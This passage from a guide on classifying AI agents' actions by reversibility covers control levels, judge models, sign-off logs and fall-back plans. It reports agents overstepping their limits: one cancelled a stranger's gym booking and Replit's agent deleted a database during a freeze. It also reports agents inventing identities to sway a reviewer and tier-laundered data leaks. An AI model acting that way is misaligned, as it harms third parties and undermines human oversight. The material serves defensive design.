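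The last row suggests that the guard's memory contributed little. Treating every web visit as irreversible, whatever the agent had read before, also stopped all 29 harmful actions, with only seven more stops than the guard. Memory would probably help even less in a hospital, where an assistant reads patient data in almost every session, so the guard would question almost every web visit. A list of approved sites might help more, but the list was empty in this test, so the results can't show how many stops it would prevent.

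The perfect score covers only 29 of the 47 runs in which the planted instructions achieved their goal. The researchers left out the rest because they couldn't identify the responsible action. The results are also for a single model, so they don't show that the guard would stop every attack on another system.

The extra stops are few, but they add to the many questions that the read/write rule already triggers. Of the 770 harmless tasks the model originally completed, only 119 would have run without a stop under the guard. A recording also can't show whether people who get a question in most of their tasks would have refused the harmful actions. Anyone asked to approve opening a web page needs to see the full address, since "Open a web page?" gives them no reason to refuse.

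### What an output sets off

An output that never leaves the organisation can still have serious effects if it triggers further work there. Earlier examples included an invoice that the accounts software pays once someone marks it "ready", and a merge that starts a deployment. In a hospital, if the assistant logs a repair ticket saying "pump 14 shows a fault", the maintenance software may send a technician to take the pump away. If the assistant got the number wrong, the ward loses a working pump and keeps the faulty one.

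Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. His medical record contained a summary produced by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health. The summary dated from around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it omitted the tonsillitis and listed chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes. It also gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

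According to an NHS representative, a member of staff noticed the mistake in the summary but got distracted while correcting it and saved the original version. The representative called this a one-off human error and said that the tool "only suggests codes and a summary to a human reviewer". That describes ordinary assistance, and it was accurate until the staff member saved the summary, after which other people and systems could treat the diabetes as a fact.

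Nolan presumes that the summary led to the invitation but doesn't establish it. The link is plausible, because English screening services get their lists of patients from doctors' records. *Diabetic eye screening*, a set of British government case studies last updated in 2023, describes a practice that recorded a patient's diabetes with the wrong codes, so the monthly data extract to the screening service left the patient out. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS Patient Screening Invitations* (2025) announced that some people had missed invitations, including for bowel and breast cancer screening, because of how doctors' practices had registered them.

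AI played no reported part in these missed invitations, but they show that a wrong entry can stop work as well as start it. The man with the false diagnosis could object because he got a letter, but if an assistant removes a patient's code while tidying the records, that patient gets no letter and may not find out until the disease has advanced. An organisation that traces what an output starts should also check what it could prevent.

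### The most serious thing it can start

An output can trigger something far more serious than itself, so it should take the class of the most serious thing it can start without a further check. This extends the worst-effect rule in *Can You Undo It?*, which Waghmare and Sufi's software applies to the effects listed for each tool. The software can't discover every trigger elsewhere in a deployment, and Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that they haven't shown it can classify hidden ones. The organisation has to add those triggers from its own inventory of actions.

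For example, the hospital's assistant sets a patient's status to "discharge today". This starts three things at noon:

- The pharmacy software adds the patient's medicines to its packing list, which staff can easily correct.
- The transport software books an ambulance, which the hospital can cancel for a fee.
- The bed software gives the patient's bed to somebody in the emergency department, who may be in it within the hour.

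The first is restorable and the second is compensable. The third, reassigning the bed, is hard to recover from because somebody has to find another bed for one of two sick people. Setting the status therefore also counts as hard to recover from, and the assistant should ask first. If a nurse had to confirm that the patient was ready to leave before the software reassigned the bed, the ambulance would be the worst unchecked result, and the status change would count as compensable.

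The check has to be able to catch the mistake. A pharmacist who confirms the doses on the packing list is doing a real check, but it doesn't establish whether the patient is going home.

The rule's main drawback is that it can put harmless actions in a strict class. The assistant might change this status field 300 times a day, mostly to values such as "awaiting scan" that trigger no further work. At 30 seconds each, a nurse would spend two and a half hours a day signing off these changes. The hospital can apply the strict class only to "discharge today". If 40 of the 300 changes are to that value, sign-off takes 20 minutes a day. The hospital could instead put the check on the bed software, which would also catch wrong statuses set by people.

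Some chains remain over-classified even then, because the rule considers what an output can start and not how often it does. For modest losses, the organisation can adjust the earlier break-even calculation by adding *q*, the chance that a wrong output starts the harmful step before anyone corrects it. A review is then worth its cost when:

*p* × *q* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Suppose a nurse now confirms every bed change, so a wrong discharge status can at worst send an unnecessary ambulance. The assistant gets 1% of these statuses wrong, and 5% of the wrong ones lead to an ambulance that costs the hospital £400. Reviewers catch 60% of errors, so a review saves 0.01 × 0.05 × £400 × 0.6 = £0.12 on average. If the review costs £0.25 of a nurse's time, the hospital can let the status change proceed without one.

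These figures are invented, but a hospital could estimate *q* by comparing its status log with its ambulance bookings. Until it does, it should keep the stricter class. Like the original rule, the calculation doesn't cover catastrophic losses or duties such as confidentiality.

### Handing work to another agent

Under the same rule, a request from one agent to another takes the class of the most serious thing the second agent can do in response without a check, even if the request is only a sentence. The request may seem less serious than it is if judged only by the first agent's permissions.

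Imagine that the hospital's letters assistant can't change appointments but can pass requests to a scheduling agent that can. A patient, Mr Okafor, emails to ask for an earlier scan. The letters assistant writes "Please find Mr Okafor a slot this week", and the scheduling agent makes room by moving another patient's scan to next month. A list of the letters assistant's permissions would not include moving appointments, even though its message caused one to be moved.

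In security, a "confused deputy" is a system with high privileges that someone with lower privileges gets to act for them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies in four other countries, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs.

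The scheduling agent should therefore act with the permissions of whoever started the request, and other software should check those permissions every time. The guidance warns against checking them only when the system starts, because an old "allow" decision can remain in force after circumstances change.

Mistakes can pass between agents as well. In another of the guidance's scenarios, part of a system fails, an agent invents a result and the next agents accept it as true. In a hospital, an assistant that can't open a patient's allergy list might write "no known allergies" in a request to an agent that prepares prescriptions. The second agent can't tell from the request whether the patient has no known allergies or the lookup failed. It should read the allergy list itself, and stop if it can't.

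A narrower handover can also lower the class. The hospital could replace free-text requests with a form that names the patient, the clinic and the latest acceptable date, and let the scheduling agent respond only by offering empty slots. At worst, the letters assistant could then trigger an unnecessary offer.

The guidance goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out almost all the hospital examples here, since they involve patient data. This advice is reasonable for an organisation that hasn't traced its handovers, but a blanket rule treats offering an empty slot the same as changing a prescription.

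### Small steps that add up

A series of low-tier actions can also produce an outcome that belongs in a higher tier, which Bahidika calls "tier laundering". In the paper's example, an agent reads a file of credentials and then sends data out in 25 small requests. The sequence as a whole should require approval, but no single request reaches the tier that does.

A hospital can produce the same result by accident, even though the term suggests a culprit. Someone asks its assistant how many patients on a ward have HIV, and it answers "one". A patient goes home that afternoon, and when someone asks again, the assistant answers "none". Neither answer names anyone, but a person who knows both answers and saw the patient leave can work out his diagnosis.

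Bahidika proposes an algorithm that considers earlier actions before each new one:

1. Look up the action's ordinary tier.
2. Add the action to a list of recent ones, and update the session's running totals, such as how many changes the agent has made, how many of its actions outsiders could see and how many sensitive files it has read.
3. Compare the recent list with known patterns of tier laundering, each of which has its own tier.
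4. If any total has passed its limit, require at least "Approve".
5. Apply the strictest tier that results from these steps.

The paper doesn't evaluate the algorithm, and Bahidika names testing it as a priority for further research. One limitation is clear from the design, which raises the tier of the next action only after the earlier ones have taken effect. If each outgoing message contains eight patients' details and the limit is ten messages, 80 patients' details will have gone out before the algorithm prompts anyone.

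The totals also cover only one session, so an agent that starts a new session, or hands half the work to another agent, gets a fresh allowance. High totals alone can't raise an action above "Approve". The two questions about HIV would probably not exceed any total, so the algorithm would catch them only if somebody had anticipated that pattern.

Choosing the limits would also be difficult. An assistant on a busy ward may have good reason to open 200 records in a morning, and a limit low enough to catch a slow leak would interrupt it constantly. The session guard in *Can You Undo It?* looks for a much simpler sequence, reading followed by a possible disclosure, and the paper at least tests it on recorded runs.

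A hospital that knows which outcome it wants to prevent can limit that outcome directly. For example, it could cap how many patients' details can be sent to any one outside recipient in a day, across all sessions and agents. For questions about a ward, the assistant could answer "fewer than five" instead of giving an exact small number, which would have made both answers about HIV the same.

### The gym waiting list

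In each hospital example, the organisation that sets the controls is also responsible for the people its agent affects. But an agent can harm someone its user has never met. Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian company, wanted an agent to book gym classes that filled up quickly. *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he was experimenting with OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh, and that his agent used Anthropic's Claude.

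The agent found that the gym's booking software had inadequate authorisation controls, which let it book classes well before booking opened. Later, when Bird was fourth on a waiting list, he asked whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel another member's reservation, and removed the person at the top of the list. Bird told the agent to put the member back, but it couldn't.

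Bird first described the episode in a blog post, and ABC News reported it on 10 August 2026. According to the Indian Express, he asked whether he could move up, which might be only a question. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to move him up, which is an instruction. He did not ask the agent to remove anyone in either account.

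The next day, a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly those involving other companies' services or other users. Such a review might have saved the stranger's place, depending on what Bird would have seen on the screen.

If the request had read "Check whether you can move up the waiting list", he would almost certainly have approved it, since it repeated his own question. But the agent checked by cancelling someone else's place, so he would have approved a cancellation that the request didn't mention. A request that showed the technical command might have been no clearer. It could have contained the word "cancel" and a booking number, and he would have had to notice that the number wasn't his.

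The wording "Remove another member from the waiting list, with no known way to put them back" would have given him a real choice. He would probably have refused, because he tried to reverse the removal as soon as he knew about it. But an agent that is still testing what a command does may not know enough to write that sentence. It is more reliable for separate software to look up who owns the booking and show that to the user, or to block any change to someone else's booking.

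Even when the request is clear, the person who benefits from the cancellation makes the decision. Another user might have clicked yes, and the member at the top of the list would have had no say. The gym could have protected that member, whatever Bird or his agent decided, by having its software let only a booking's owner or the gym's staff cancel it.

A hospital that lets patients manage appointments online is in the same position as the gym. A patient's own agent may try any command the booking system accepts, and the hospital won't have set that agent's control levels or seen its sign-off requests. The booking system therefore has to check that every cancellation request comes from the patient who holds the appointment, someone authorised to act for them or the clinic's staff.

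## Applying the classification at run time and correcting it

An organisation sets its control levels in advance, but an agent fills in the details of each call as it works. Suppose a travel company's agent has a tool called "update booking". One call moves a passenger from seat 14C to 15C. The next changes the surname on his ticket, and if the new spelling doesn't match his passport, the airline may turn him away at the gate. The company needs a way to decide which control level applies before each call runs. It can write fixed rules, rely on labels that came with the tool, or have a second model judge each call.

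### Fixed rules

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a common order for applying fixed rules. The software first blocks anything on a deny list, then allows anything on an allow list, and sends everything else to a person. The travel company might deny refunds to a card that didn't pay for the booking, allow seat changes on the same flight, and leave name changes to its staff.

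With this order, an action that nobody thought of goes to a person, unless a careless allow rule lets it through. *Can You Undo It?* warns against treating a database command as harmless just because it begins with SELECT, which is normally used to read data, since the command can also call a function that changes something. Allowing a few exact forms, such as looking up one booking by its number, is safer than allowing everything that doesn't contain a dangerous word.

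Fixed rules give the same result every time, but they miss whatever their author left out, as the software that checks invoices does. A rule that allows goodwill refunds of up to £50 will allow four in a week to the same passenger unless it also limits repeats. Each extra condition has to be kept up to date. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework*, very fine distinctions become a maintenance burden, while coarse ones block safe actions.

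### Labels that come with the tool

According to OpenAI's documentation, builders using its early GPT Actions, which let people connect their own versions of ChatGPT to outside services, could mark each operation with a flag called "isConsequential". If the flag was true, ChatGPT had to ask the user before every run. If it was false, the user could choose to always allow the operation. If the builder left the flag out, ChatGPT treated GET requests, the web's usual way of fetching data, as not consequential and everything else as consequential.

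That default is a read/write rule, so it would allow a GET request with a patient's name in the URL without a check. The flag also left the choice to the builder, who had a reason to limit interruptions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI systems to tools, replaces the single flag with several hints. A tool's maker can declare that the tool only reads, that its changes may be destructive, or that it deals with an "open world" of outside parties, such as websites, rather than a closed system. The specification warns that software shouldn't trust these hints unless it trusts their source, because the maker of a malicious tool can declare it read-only.

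Even accurate hints lose information. Waghmare and Sufi mapped the hints to their five reversibility classes. They classed read-only tools as "no effect" and all other open-world tools as "irreversible". Of the rest, they classed destructive tools as "hard to recover" and the others as "restorable". They found usable hints for 481 of the 536 tools in their catalogue and compared the results with their own draft classes.

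The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. All 13 tools with the draft class "compensable" were among them, because the hints can't express that a refund or cancellation would put things right.

The difference would have changed whether the agent had to ask for sign-off for 61 of the 118 tools, but not for the other 57. Following the hints, the agent would have skipped sign-off for 20 of the 150 tools that needed it under the draft classes (13%) and asked for it for 41 of the 331 that didn't (12%). Ten of the 20 were rated too low because of read-only hints on tools that Waghmare and Sufi had classed as irreversible.

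These percentages aren't error rates, because the draft classes haven't been shown to be correct, and Sufi's own review disputed many of them. In some of the 61 cases, the tool's maker may have been right. A company can still use the hints safely if it lets them make a call's treatment stricter but never looser. It would then lose some time to the 41 high ratings, and its own rules would still have to catch the 20 low ones.

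### A model that judges the call

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that uses both developer-assigned labels and a language model to decide which actions need the user's approval. The developers mark each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The prototype asks the user before uploading a file, which is marked "always", but scrolls without asking because scrolling is marked "never". Clicking a button is marked "maybe" because it could open a menu or buy a flight, so the language model looks at the proposed click and decides whether the user must approve it.

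This way, the model judges only the cases that a label can't settle, although an action wrongly labelled "never" skips the model. Such a system is also hard to tune. Mozannar and colleagues had no correct answers to measure against when deciding how readily their agents should ask the user for help, so they chose the wording of the instruction by trying the system out.

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, its coding agent, uses a model in place of most user approvals. According to the company's engineering post of March 2026, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without the model's review. For other actions, a quick check flags doubtful calls, and a slower check uses reasoning to evaluate them. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

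Anthropic reported that the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The 17% rests on about nine missed cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic was testing its own product, though it did publish an unflattering figure.

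Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the judge replaces. It catches about five in six of these actions, so somebody who had switched off every permission prompt is better off with it, but somebody who read each prompt carefully may be worse off. The travel company can't apply either figure to its bookings, because the tests used coding work. It also can't rank the judge against the MCP hints, because one was measured on calls and the other on tools.

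The methods work best together. Fixed rules can settle the clear cases, and a judge can check what the rules let through, where it might flag the fourth goodwill refund in a week. But the judge shouldn't be able to release an action that the rules reserve for a person, because text that misled the agent may also mislead the judge. The surname change should go to a member of staff even if the judge rates it harmless.

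### Singapore's checkpoint for financial agents

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper written with banks and technology firms. The paper proposes a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution.

The agent first submits a structured record, called a governance envelope, of what it intends to do, why, and what evidence supports it, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's summary, *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. The software first confirms the agent's identity against a register, then checks the action against the institution's rules, which can come from regulation, company policy, product terms or a customer's own instructions. It then chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute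 or observe.

Escalation calls in a person, so it corresponds to "sign-off first". According to Fintech News Singapore, an observed action goes ahead but is flagged for monitoring. That is weaker than "proceed and notify" unless the flag reaches someone in time to reverse the action.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors behind the choice of outcome: reversibility, the money involved, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and how new or unusual the action is. The last is a useful addition to role, task, system and risk. A $900 payment to a regular supplier may be within every limit and still deserve review if the agent makes it at three in the morning and has never paid anyone at that hour. A bank can detect this only if it already knows how the agent normally behaves.

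Boksic also quotes SAFR's criticism that escalation today is often just "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. SAFR's own log is append-only, so software can add entries but not alter old ones. Each entry contains the envelope, the mandate the agent acted under, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time taken at each stage.

The envelope's weakness is that the agent writes it. Boksic reports that SAFR acknowledges the risk that an attacker could get an agent to submit a false but consistent account. Boksic works for Treblle, which sells software that records traffic between programs and so benefits from this argument, but the point is sound. Fintech News Singapore describes an alternative in which a gateway intercepts the agent's outgoing calls. A gateway can record what the agent actually sent, but not the agent's reasons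 for sending it.

SAFR is aimed at agents that act on their own rather than those that only produce recommendations for a person to review. A bank that applied it literally would check an agent that refuses loans, but might not check one that only recommends refusals, even if loan officers always accept them.

Banks don't have to follow SAFR. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate future guidance. SAFR's case studies come from firms including Mastercard and Visa, which also helped write the SAFR paper. The case studies are good evidence that companies can build such a checkpoint, but weaker evidence of how many mistakes it would catch.

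### What too many stops cost

If the travel company requires sign-off for every use of "update booking", its agent might stop 400 times a day. At two minutes each, review takes 13.3 hours a day, which is nearly two people's full-time work. If the company gives the job to one employee with three hours to spare, she has 27 seconds for each request. She can't compare a surname with a passport scan in that time, so she will approve whatever looks ordinary, which may include the misspelled surname.

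The break-even rule treats the share of errors a reviewer catches as fixed, but that share is likely to fall as requests pile up. Over-classification, meaning too strict a control level, can therefore make the dangerous actions less safe. (*A Two-Dimensional Framework* uses the word for the opposite mistake.)

Of the 400 stops, 310 are seat changes. Once the company gives these their own entry in the inventory and lets them proceed, 90 requests remain, and the employee can spend two minutes on each within her three hours.

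A review load can be large even when actions are classified correctly. Hsu and colleagues cite a report from Stripe that each week it merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes after human review. If each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 217 hours a week. Code that handles payments may well justify that time, but a company should work out the hours before it promises that a person checks everything.

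### How often people accept

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's post on auto mode. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users let the agent approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them have probably moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it.

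The 93% doesn't show how many prompts people accept by reflex, since most of what a coding agent proposes may be fine. It also comes from a single product used largely by programmers, and the rate in a claims office could be quite different. However, Hsu and colleagues conclude from decades of automation research, including studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, that people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged.

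An agent may also try to influence its reviewer. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* reports that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 evaluation runs disclosed by Britain's AI Security Institute. Nobody outside the tests was harmed. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve the code. This is another reason for the approval screen to take its details from separate software, as in the gym example, rather than from the agent.

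### Correcting the classification from the log

Hsu and colleagues use approval logs to decide how autonomous a deployment is in practice. In their tier T2, a person approves every material action and sees exactly which resource it will affect. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. If a company configures its agent for T2 but the log shows people consistently approving actions by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the deployment as T3.

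Moving an agent to a more autonomous tier recognises the freedom it already has, so the company can no longer count careful approval among its safeguards. At T3, Hsu and colleagues test the handover instead: whether the agent asks at the right moments, how long the person takes to respond and gain control, and what the agent does in the meantime. They add that an agent with no approvals but a well-tested way of failing safely may be less dangerous than one that depends on an inattentive person. For the travel company, a hard limit on refunds could be a better safeguard than a reviewer who isn't paying attention.

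Review times are the easiest evidence to collect, but an average can be misleading. Suppose the employee's 90 reviews took two minutes each on average, as planned. Eighty of them might have taken five seconds each, which is too short to open and read a passport scan. The other ten might have taken about 17 minutes each because those requests arrived during lunch.

An edit is better evidence that someone read the request, provided it changes something important, such as a fare, and doesn't just add "Kind regards". Refusals are harder to interpret, since a month without any could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that nobody was checking the requests.

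The company can distinguish between these two explanations by planting errors. Hsu and colleagues recommend adding requests that are clearly wrong, with software that blocks them even if the reviewer approves. The travel company could plant 20 among the roughly 2,000 real requests it gets each month. If the employee catches 12, her measured rate is 60%, but with only 20 trials her true rate could be about 40% to 80%. That is precise enough to distinguish her from someone who catches 5%, but not to detect a decline from 60% to 50%. For a fair test, the planted requests should copy the agent's own past mistakes.

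The log also has to record what the reviewer approved. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance chiefs who tie each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that an agent can't alter the payment afterwards. An entry that contains only "payment approved" wouldn't protect anyone or help identify which kinds of payment go wrong.

A sign-off log can show that a control level is too strict or that a review has become a formality, but not that a level is too loose, because actions that proceed without sign-off never appear in it. The company therefore has to check a random sample of those actions, and trace complaints and reversals back to the entry that allowed them. If it checks 300 seat changes and finds six that separated a parent from a small child, it should add a rule that sends bookings with children to a person.

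### Changes that reopen a classification

A classification is valid only for the deployment somebody examined. Hsu and colleagues want each assessment to include a list of changes that would invalidate it or require repeating part of the testing. The table adapts that idea to the inventory of actions.

| What changes | Why the old level may be wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new or updated tool | It may combine with existing tools, for example to read a mailbox and post to a website | Add its actions to the inventory and follow their outputs |
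| A new credential | Calls that used to fail may now succeed | List what the credential allows |
| A new model or new instructions | The agent may try other routes or make different mistakes | Retest the barriers, the judge and the reviewers |
| A new downstream trigger | A harmless entry may now start a payment | Trace the output again |
| An incident or near miss | Something the company assumed was false | Raise the level, then check every action that relies on the same assumption |

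Hsu and colleagues also include a new owner, the removal of an important control and new links between agents.

Downstream triggers are the easiest of these to miss, because the people who add them may not know the agent exists. Suppose the travel company's finance team starts paying compensation automatically on any booking with the code "delay". The agent has been adding that code as a note for months, and each note it adds now triggers a payment. The company could require anyone who adds a rule to the booking system to check the inventory first.

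A tool's supplier could also change a hint from "destructive" to "read-only" in a routine update without the company noticing. Until somebody has checked the updated tool, the company could treat its calls as irreversible, like those of an unknown tool. IMDA recommends defining responsibilities with outside vendors, so the contract is a good place to require notice of such updates.

Some changes will still go unreported. Hsu and colleagues mention that every assessment could expire after a set number of days unless somebody renews it. Renewal takes time even when nothing has changed, but an expiry date would have made the university review its forgotten withdrawal rule.

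After an incident, the company has to consider more than the action that went wrong. In the gym's case, every other agent with access to the booking software could have cancelled a stranger's reservation too.

### Who may change a level

Anyone who notices a problem, including the employee who reviews the requests, should be able to raise a control level immediately. A mistaken increase usually only wastes time. Each increase should have a date, perhaps two weeks later, by which the action's owner either confirms or withdraws it. Otherwise temporary restrictions will accumulate until the agent is stopping 400 times a day again.

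Lowering a level needs more care. The owner of the outcome should decide, with the agreement of someone who doesn't benefit from the time saved. The head of bookings wants a shorter queue and the agent's supplier wants its product to look capable, so neither should decide alone. The agent should have no way to make the change itself.

*Can You Undo It?* requires a recorded reason for lowering an action's class and doesn't allow a disclosure's class to be lowered. If the lower class depends on a saved copy, the software must confirm before each call that the copy exists, and restore the stricter class if it doesn't.

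The company can also test a looser rule before relying on it. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026), a paper on agents in financial markets, puts each new risk rule through validation, test cases and "shadow mode" before enforcing it, and keeps a way to roll it back. In shadow mode, the new rule runs alongside the old one without controlling anything. Before letting seat changes proceed without review, the travel company could run the new rule in shadow mode for ten working days, covering about 3,100 seat changes, and list every change that the rule would have allowed but a reviewer refused. An empty list supports the new rule only if the reviewers also caught the planted errors, which would show that they were reading the requests.

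### Falling back to drafting only

After a serious incident, the company may not know which actions are affected. It can then let the agent keep drafting while people do everything else. Telling the agent to stop acting isn't enough, as Replit's agent showed when it deleted a database during a declared freeze. The company has to make the other actions impossible:

1. Withdraw every credential that lets the agent send, book, pay or change records.
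2. Hold any actions that are already in a queue or scheduled for later.
3. Switch off the jobs and rules that act on drafts, such as a nightly mailing of saved letters.
4. Attempt one harmless action of each kind and confirm that it fails.

Hsu and colleagues expect the most autonomous deployments to have a tested safe state, and they measure how long an agent takes to reach it. The company should rehearse moving an agent into that state before it needs to. It may find, for example, that the same credential is used to create drafts and to send them, so withdrawing it would stop the drafting too.

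The staff also need time to take over. If the agent normally completes 3,000 actions a day, checking and carrying out that many drafts at two minutes each takes 100 hours, or a full day's work for about 14 people. A company with five people available can handle 1,050 a day. It has to decide beforehand whose bookings come first, such as those of passengers flying within two days, and tell everyone else to expect a delay. Otherwise, its staff will rush through all 3,000 and approve mistakes without checking properly. If the company can identify which assumption failed, it can avoid much of this work and delay by having staff take over only the actions that rely on that assumption.

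Restoring the agent's permissions lowers the control levels again, so it needs the same approval as any other reduction. Once the company has found the cause and tested the repair, it should restore one kind of action at a time. It could start with seat changes, because staff can usually reverse a wrong one before the flight.
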